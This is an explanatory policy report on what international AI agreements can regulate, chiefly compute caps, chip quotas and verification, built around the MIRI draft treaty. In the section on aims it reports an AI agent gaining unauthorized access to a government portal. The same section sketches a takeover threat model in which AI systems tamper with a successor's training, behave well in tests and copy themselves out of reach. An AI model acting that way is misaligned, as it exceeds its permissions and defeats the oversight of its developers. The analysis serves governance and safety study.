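# Matching what an AI agreement regulates to the risk it targets

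## What can an AI agreement regulate, and what can it be for?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules that two or more states accept about how they and the companies on their territory build or use AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier AI, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones at many tasks.

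An agreement has to regulate something that an official can name, count or fine, such as a chip, a building, a computation, a file or a company, rather than "AI" in general. The choice matters because a rule can work perfectly on its object and still not reduce the harm. For instance, a ban on new data centers does not stop a criminal from using a model that is already on their servers.

### One system, from factory to harm

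The example here is an invented model of a plausible size for a leading company. Its history starts with chipmaking equipment, above all the lithography machines that use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones, and few firms could replace it, so governments treat such tools as a chokepoint. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, a committee of the US House of Representatives has advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on this equipment and further restrict China's access.

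The machines go to a chip factory. The American company Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, along with those of most of Nvidia's rivals. The UN board puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Buyers pay for speed at arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about a million billion (10<sup>15</sup>) of them per second. Analysts still use the H100 as the common yardstick, and they measure other chips' computing power in "H100-equivalents".

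Suppose that 100,000 H100s are in one data center, connected by fast cables so that they can all work on one problem. With cooling, they draw about 150 megawatts, roughly what 120,000 American homes use. The building's owner may not be the one using the chips, since cloud companies rent them out by the hour, and the customer may be in another country.

A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. The training run begins with pretraining, in which a program shows the model pieces of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model can write, program and answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model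 attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

A rule of thumb gives the size of the job: pretraining takes about six FLOP for each weight and each token. If the invented model has a trillion weights and reads 50 trillion tokens, the total comes to

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

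At a realistic 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second and finish the training run in just under three months. The UN board reports that the computing power used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which works out to about a millionfold increase.

Training produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the trained model, called inference, takes far less compute than training it, at about two FLOP per weight per token. A thousand-token answer therefore takes 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, or two seconds of one H100 at full speed. In practice, the weights must be spread over a dozen or more chips because no single H100 has enough memory to hold them, and serving millions of customers takes many more. But one stolen copy can run on a couple of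 servers in a back room, whereas training the model required a site that satellites can photograph.

Deployment is the step at which the developer puts the model into service. The developer may offer it through an app with filters that block some requests, or keep it in-house for its own research. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. The next step is use, when somebody gives the model a task. In the invented case, nobody outside the industry is harmed until this step, when an extortion gang gets a copy of the model, retrains it slightly so that it stops refusing, uses it to find a way into a hospital's network, and locks the patient records.

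The developer makes most of the decisions in building and releasing an AI system, including how large the training run should be, which dangers to test for, how well to guard the weights, and whom to serve. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek are developers, and a ministry or an army could be one too. The developer is involved from booking the chips to launching the product, but its influence ends when the weights leave its control. In the hospital's case, that happened just before the damage.

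### What a rule can attach to

Five things along this path can serve as the regulated object of an agreement, the thing to which its duties attach.

| Regulated object | What it is | A rule that could attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | A processor for AI work, which parties can count singly or in H100-equivalents | A chip quota: a limit on how many AI chips a party may make, buy, own or operate |
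| Data center | A site that houses, powers and connects the chips | A duty to register every site above a certain size and admit inspectors |
| Training run | The computation that sets or changes a model's weights | A compute cap: a limit on the total FLOP a run may use |
| Model | The trained system, which exists as a set of weights | A ban on release until the model passes tests for dangerous abilities |
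| Developer | The company or state body that trains models | A duty to guard weights, report incidents or restrict certain research |

Chipmaking equipment shares a row with chips because rules on the equipment work by changing how many chips exist. Rules about deployment and use apply either to the model (for example, whether anyone may release it) or to the developer (for example, whom it may serve).

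These categories can overlap. The UN board discusses a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check for that notice before renting out large amounts of computing power. Developers would file the notice and data centers would enforce the rule, but it makes sense to class the scheme as regulating training runs, because the duty to notify arises from them.

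Of the five, the model is probably the hardest to define. Unlike a chip, which has a serial number, a model changes whenever its developer trains it further. States have no settled test for when it has become a new model, or for which models are advanced enough to count. Before the first US-China talks on AI under President Trump, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

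### What an agreement can be for

Negotiators may want to slow a capability race, a competition in which states or developers advance AI faster than each would choose if the others also slowed. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that when two rivals know nothing about each other's testing, leaders on each side will assume the other is sacrificing safety for speed. For example, a company that hears a competitor will launch in two weeks might cut a two-month safety test to ten days and ship a model with a flaw the full test would have caught. In 2026, deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance came to be called pacing.

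A different aim is to prevent misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm, as the gang did at the hospital. Governments worry most about biological misuse, such as a few people with little training following a model's guidance to grow a dangerous virus and release it. A text from Tsinghua University in Beijing describes the same fear, that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

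An agreement may also aim to keep advanced AI from non-parties, the states that have not joined. If the parties hold back for a year, a government outside the agreement could steal the weights of one party's best model, run them on chips bought through a front company, and use the model to shut down a neighbor's power grid. The parties' restraint would then have helped a state that had accepted no limits. This differs from misuse by criminals in a way that matters for the rules, because a state has money, territory and an intelligence service, and no police force can arrest it.

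The remaining aim is to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. A small incident that points that way occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The intrusion was isolated and fell well short of loss of control. A real loss of control might begin with automated AI R&D, which is AI research carried out largely by AI systems. Those systems could tamper with the training of their successor, which could then behave well in tests and copy itself to computers its developer cannot reach before anyone notices. Sheehan includes the ability to deliberately evade a human operator among the dangers that both countries should learn to test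 for.

These aims overlap. A race shortens the tests that might catch a model prone to escape, and a stolen copy of a model can pass from a government to a gang. They still need separate treatment, because each requires different people to change their conduct. A few companies and two governments set the pace of the race, whereas almost anyone could misuse a model, and loss of control could start inside a single developer that has broken no rule.

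### How to tell whether a rule fits its aim

Four questions help to judge any pairing of an object with an aim:

1. Does the rule act on a necessary step towards the harm?
2. Does it cover all the actors who could cause the harm?
3. Can those actors substitute something that the rule leaves unregulated?
4. Can other states check compliance?

Arms control offers a test case with a known outcome. In 1972, as part of the SALT I accords, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for long-range ballistic missiles, meaning silos in the ground and tubes on submarines. The harm at issue was nuclear attack. A missile cannot fly without a launcher, so the freeze acted on a necessary step, at least for attack by missile. The two countries owned nearly all such launchers, though Britain, France and China had small forces that the agreement didn't cover. Checking was easy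 for arms control because a silo takes months to dig, satellites could photograph it, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Substitution undid much of this, because the freeze didn't limit how many warheads one missile could carry. The Americans had begun putting three on each Minuteman III missile in 1970, and the Soviets followed with missiles that carried as many as ten. Both stocks of warheads grew through the decade while the launcher limits largely held. START I, signed in 1991, also limited warheads, which required on-site inspections because satellites can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

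A rule can be clear, popular with its signatories and well observed, and still miss its aim. An AI rule can also suit one aim but not another. Developing a new frontier model requires a large training run, which is the UN board's first argument for regulating computing power. But a gang that already has a model's weights does not need a training run of that size. A rule that binds five companies may therefore cover nearly everyone who matters in a race to build frontier models, but very few of the people who might misuse them.

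AI hardware has substitutes too. The UN board points out that developers can get around checks on where chips are by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. In a May 2026 report that Fudan University summarizes, Anthropic warned that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American models by using computing power abroad and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

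The board considers it possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much computing power there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and inference, but it finds current techniques inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings to another party. The things states can check may therefore differ from the things that make a model dangerous, as launchers differed from warheads in nuclear arms control. This is one reason many proposals regulate several objects at once.

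### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between the United States and China, the two countries that build the most advanced systems, limits chips, data centers, training runs, models or developers, and neither does any wider treaty. At their September summit in Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and a safety channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. The dialogue covers the testing of models before release and includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that both favored at least "minimum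 guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was; BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also ruled out strong regulation of the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise concerns a use of AI and limits none of the five objects. The same is true of the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons, which the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before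 the September talks, described as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Chips bound for China do face limits, but the United States sets these alone through export licenses, and it tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Sheehan judged in July that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible for now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

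## Do caps on training runs slow a capability race?

A compute cap, the limit on a training run's total FLOP, might slow a race because it addresses the reason rivals scale up. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. If a developer stayed at today's size while its competitor kept growing at that rate, it would be training with a twenty-fifth of the competitor's compute after two years. Some developers might prefer to stop scaling up, but only if they believe the others have stopped too. A cap sets the same limit for everyone and, if developers can verify that it is being followed, gives them reason to believe the others have stopped.

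A country that pauses AI development alone gains little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely.

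The MIRI drafters would rather limit what models can do. They settled for capping training FLOP because developers can estimate FLOP before training, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities that early. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit hindered work on larger warheads without requiring either side to judge the other's designs.

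### The numbers in the MIRI draft

The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require no report for runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. For a run between those limits, the developer must first report the code, the data and the expected FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and an international technical body may monitor it and order a pause. An earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It treated a run as approved if the inspecting agency didn't respond within 30 days. The newer wording lets each country veto the other's medium-sized runs, which is more reassuring but also much easier to abuse.

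These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. The hypothetical trillion-weight model in the previous section would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, 300 times the cap. The draft would therefore set frontier training back several years, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its parties scrap warships they already had. Existing models could stay in use, partly because many are publicly downloadable, but no one could train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

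Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Among domestic rules, the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set one of 10<sup>26</sup>. Those two thresholds only trigger extra duties, however, so a developer may still exceed them.

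A site with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of top speed, would finish a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in about seven hours. A party with such a site could break the cap overnight, so the other parties can be confident it is complying only if they monitor the chips. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about five years to finish the same run.

### How a cap erodes

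A cap counts operations, and researchers keep finding ways to get a better model out of each operation. Let *g* be the factor by which training efficiency improves in a year, so that a run next year needs only 1/*g* of the FLOP to match a run today. A cap *C* then permits, after *t* years, a model that would have taken

*C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If algorithmic progress multiplies training efficiency by *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years is equivalent to a run of *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3. Efficiency gains then make up for a 100-fold difference in compute when 3<sup>*t*</sup> = 100, which gives *t* = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produces what 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have produced when the parties signed. A year later, it matches the hypothetical frontier model.

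The parties could respond by lowering the cap. At *g* = 3 they would have to divide it by three every year, and after 4.2 years it would be 10<sup>22</sup>, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no report. Small clusters would become a problem well before then. The 16 unmonitored H100s that needed five years for a run at the original cap could train an equally good model in about one year after 18 months of progress, and after 4.2 years they would need 18 days. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the end point of this trend, when a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model and governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

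Lowering the cap also takes agreement. The technical body MIRI proposes could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. In the work that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Miotti and Wasil suggest an annual meeting to review the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

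A cap on training compute can still slow a race even as efficiency gains erode it. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, together they improve training by a factor of 15 a year. Under a cap, only the threefold gain remains. On a logarithmic scale, which researchers usually use to plot this kind of progress, that is about 40% of the former pace. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, progress under the cap continues at nearly 60% of its former pace. These estimates assume that the rate of efficiency improvement, *g*, stays the same once the cap is in force, which is doubtful.

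### How fast does efficiency improve?

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 230 models. Progress was uneven. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Later estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates models on a common capability scale and looks for those that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model. The median estimate was that the compute needed fell about tenfold a year, but individual estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* cites estimates between 3-fold and 60-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms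 cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold annual gains, which he guesses AI companies calculate by comparing each new model with the previous year's methods.

Compute was also growing during the period all these figures cover, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times, or roughly 2.5 times a year. In small models, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the difference came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design when the performance target was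 easy and 29 times as efficient when it was harder. The team extrapolated to 2017 compute levels and estimated an advantage of about 77 times.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a similarly modest rate from a different experiment. They trained small models on combinations of each year's published methods and each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12 over that period, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9 per year.

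| Annual gain *g* | Basis | Years until a cap loses a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 at most | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 11 or more |
| 1.9 | Patel and Han, small runs | 7.3 |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 10 | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.0 |
| 60 | Top of the range in *The Closing Window* | 1.1 |

The top two rows support a cap, but they probably overstate how well it would work. Both experiments used at most roughly 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. MIRI's cap is 100,000 times higher, so many methods that fail in tiny models could still work under it. Davidson argues that holding compute fixed would reduce the measured gains only slightly, because he thinks companies compare methods every few months, and compute does not grow much in between. But his argument is about a freeze, while MIRI's cap would cut the largest runs to a small fraction of their present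 size, and methods tuned for huge runs would lose some of their value at the smaller scale.

Developers barred from larger training runs would also presumably move their best people, and the chips they had set aside for scaling, to work on efficiency. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised this problem about a related proposal to limit pretraining, noting that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A cap would most likely lower *g* somewhat through the smaller scale and raise it somewhat through the extra work on efficiency, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

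### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of such values over a large text, so a lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

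*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, examines the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. METR estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

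Suppose all of this came from better algorithms, and efficiency in general sped up by the same factor. The logarithm of *g* would then be seven times larger, and a cap that lasts 4.2 years at *g* = 3 would last about seven months. But *g* would be 3<sup>7</sup>, or nearly 2,200 a year, which is more than five times the highest published estimate, so other causes must have contributed. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it mixes efficiency gains with growth in compute. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the two.

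A slow start may explain much of the rest. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and suggests that it then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used idle compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's own curve, published in December, also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. However, a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that gains in compute efficiency make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

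The data therefore don't determine *g*, but they make it risky to plan around a value of 3. Even if the logarithm of *g* has only doubled, making *g* 9, a cap would lose its factor of 100 in 2.1 years, barely longer than the parties would need to settle the inspection rules.

### What a pretraining cap misses

Techkoll reports that broad indices of capability show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Researchers at METR suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long output, a skill that can improve while pretraining loss hardly changes. If so, much progress happens outside pretraining.

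Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of capability gains that come after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss cannot reflect such gains because it measures the model before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. A cap on pretraining alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

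The MIRI draft avoids this mistake by counting reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and large searches over training settings towards the total. It also sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of older models. Without that limit, developers could use the frontier models of 2026 as strong starting points for years of reinforcement learning.

Inference is harder to cap. A model often does better when it writes out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and this involves no training run because its weights stay the same. At two FLOP per weight per token, the invented trillion-weight model could produce 500 billion tokens before using as many operations as one training run at the cap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to the few months when developers scaled up inference, used more reinforcement learning and began releasing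 models that reason in text, but it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the three. One of its four measures, a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Cleaner training text also improves a model without adding to the number of operations. In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounted for most of the gain. They suspect that careful filtering matters less in very large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. A cap would keep models smaller and so might make good data more valuable. A party could also use its older and larger models to write the training text for a capped run, and the FLOP used to write it would count as inference rather than training.

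### Restricting the research itself

MIRI proposes restricting the research that raises *g*. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable because progress comes from both compute and algorithms, and capability would keep advancing if only one were stopped. Steady gains at *g* = 3 would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. They worry more about a sudden advance on the scale of the transformer, which could use up two years of a cap's margin with little warning. They also fear that an approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less compute from the start.

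The draft would restrict improvements in general-purpose training that significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the compute required, training methods that work across scattered unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website covered any improvement in frontier AI efficiency and all research into computer AI outside machine learning. Scientists will find the narrower wording easier to accept, but someone must now decide whether an improvement is "significant", often before anyone has tried it at scale.

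To check compliance, states would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, track where they work, place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations, and protect whistleblowers, with asylum if necessary. The drafters think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also get evidence from medium-sized training runs, which may use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code, or a model more capable than expected for the FLOP used to train it, would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

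Even a partly effective ban would help a great deal. If it cut *g* from 3 to 1.5, a cap would take 11 years to weaken by a factor of 100.

Detection is the weak point. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but they admit that work on alternative kinds of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware. The importance of data makes detection harder, because sorting web pages and testing which mixture trains the better model look much like the routine work of any software company. Patel and Han note AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do a lot of this work by trial and error. Tracking a few hundred key people also becomes less informative as AI systems take over more of the research.

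There are legal and political objections too. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. The nearest precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The drafters also accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They answer that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, possibly in fewer than ten people. Readers who already think superintelligence is close will find this persuasive, but a state that doesn't would be giving up scientific freedom for protection against something it does not expect.

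### Compute as a filter or as a ceiling

Some researchers object to using compute at all. Sara Hooker, whose criticism Scholefield and colleagues summarize, points out that the link between training compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, which limits compute's value as a proxy for risk. GPT-4o and o3 illustrate the problem, at least for rules that count only pretraining compute.

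Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter". They argue that large training runs are more likely to produce dangerous models, so regulators can use a run's size to decide which models deserve a closer look, then rely on tests and audits. The alternatives are worse for this purpose because a model's design is hard to quantify, there is no standard measure of data quality, and capability is hard to predict in advance.

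Much of the disagreement can be resolved by distinguishing a threshold used as a filter from one used as a ceiling. A filter can tolerate a loose connection between compute and capability, because the developer of a harmless model above the line faces little more than an audit. MIRI's cap is a ceiling, with no later test to correct it. If it is too high, it permits dangerous models, and if it is too low, the parties give up useful systems for nothing. MIRI knowingly chose a low number, partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to MIRI's proposal than to Heim and Koessler's, and the modest case for a filter does little to support a ban.

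But a filter does less to slow a race. Scholefield and colleagues propose a filter treaty in which training runs above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Two rivals could both pass every audit and keep scaling as fast as before. The institutes would slow them only if they found unacceptable risks, and the UK's institute has stated that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

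## Do limits on chips and data centers slow a capability race?

Much of the progress that a compute cap misses still needs chips. Developers use them to test training methods, sort data and let a model reason at length before it answers. A limit on hardware could therefore slow more kinds of progress than a limit on training runs. It could also slow other uses of AI, because the chips that train a frontier model can later be used to answer customers' questions.

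### Four rules about hardware

A chip quota leaves the size of a training run open, because a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed means the top speed of one chip, and utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Under a quota of 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the number in the hypothetical data center, the trillion-weight model would take 2.4 years to train. Few developers would start a run that long, because better methods would turn up before it ended. In practice, then, a quota limits the size of models. The quota also leaves fewer chips for the experiments that produce better methods.

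Users would also notice a quota, because the computation in that one training run could instead supply 150 billion thousand-token answers. A company that depends on subscriptions would probably cut research first, but a government that thought the race decisive might shut down chatbots instead. A quota alone could therefore badly hurt ordinary services while barely slowing the most determined competitor.

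The parties would also have to count computing power instead of chips. A quota of 10,000 chips would allow more computing power whenever an owner replaced old chips with new ones, and Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe how quickly Nvidia's chips have improved. The quota would have to cover slower chips too, because a buyer could combine many of them. American export controls assume that officials can prevent this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls don't give them the means to do so.

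A cap on new chip production works slowly. Suppose output has doubled every year and chips last five years. The stock in use is then about 1.9 times the latest year's output. If the parties froze output, the stock would keep growing for four more years, to about 2.6 times its starting size. A complete ban would shrink the stock as chips wore out, but it would also give up all the ordinary services that new chips could provide. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore keeps a ban in reserve, in case states cannot monitor production or stop smuggling. Under a ban, inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they were making only other kinds of chip. There would be few sites to visit, since two or three plants probably support the process behind most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need.

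Requiring chips to be kept in monitored data centers does not by itself slow a capability race. The requirement is meant to let other states check whether a party is obeying some further limit. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working alongside the staff of data centers and laboratories, where they could question employees and physically examine the machines. Ordinary services could continue, but their owners would have to allow the inspectors on site.

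A limit on what the chips may run is the most direct of these rules. Existing models could keep serving customers while developers trained no new ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that politicians who want to slow AI and have no better method ready might order companies to devote all their compute to external inference. The word "external" matters because any AI systems that do a developer's research also run as inference, so a ban on training alone would not stop them. Leicht finds limits on inputs such as compute easy to measure and to agree on, but fairly easy to game.

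### What 16 chips can do

The MIRI draft combines the last two rules with a compute cap. It allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities, a cluster that Scher and colleagues priced at about $500,000 in 2025. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, so the round figure of 10<sup>15</sup> is about 1% too high. At 40% utilization the cluster delivers

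16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

It reaches 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the size at which the draft requires a report, in 18 days. It takes 100 times as long, about five years, to reach the banned size of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Nvidia's newer B200 runs at about 2.25 times the round figure for the H100's speed. Both chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training.

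| Unmonitored cluster | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 18 days | 5.0 years |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 16 B200s, 16-bit | 8 days | 2.2 years |
| 16 B200s, 8-bit | 4 days | 1.1 years |
| 7 B200s, 16-bit | 18 days | 5.0 years |

The draft's unit, the H100-equivalent, accounts for the newer chip, since 16 H100-equivalents is only seven B200s. It doesn't account for number format, so negotiators would have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole FLOP. If it does, the smallest clusters would reach the cap in half the time.

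In a year, 16 H100s can perform 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is a fifth of the banned size but 20 times the size that requires a report. The chip limit therefore strongly supports enforcement of the ban but does little to enforce the reporting requirement. A single H100 passes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 290 days, so inspectors would have to monitor every chip in the world to make unreported runs physically impossible within a year. For runs between the two thresholds, the parties would depend on honest developers and whistleblowers.

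If the ban were the only concern, the parties could allow larger clusters, because reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year takes about 80 H100s. The stricter limit of 16 leaves room for better algorithms, but if efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to fall to five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half.

A low compute cap also makes violations harder to detect inside monitored sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips did to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so its managers could hide the run in less than 0.1% of them. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>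 FLOP, a forbidden run would take at least 8% of the year's chip-hours and be far harder to hide. A low cap thus keeps small clusters harmless for longer, but it requires nearly perfect accounts from large ones.

To check the register, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether they get the same result. They would need a data center that both sides trusted with each other's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to arrange. Power consumption is easier to measure, but they doubt that inspectors could use it to reliably tell training from inference when a state is trying to disguise one as the other.

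### Why count chips instead of looking for buildings?

Large data centers are attractive to regulate because they take months to build, draw as much power as a small city and can't move. But a data center may hold a bank's records or a film archive, so officials who register large sites still need to know what kind of chips are inside. An owner who wants to avoid registration can also split the same chips among several smaller buildings.

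Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers, but expect monitoring chips to be more reliable. They think that covert data centers may be hard to detect, and that chips are more closely tied to the activity an agreement is meant to control. Only a handful of factories make the chips, so inspectors can record them as they leave and track them from there, whereas hidden data centers could be anywhere.

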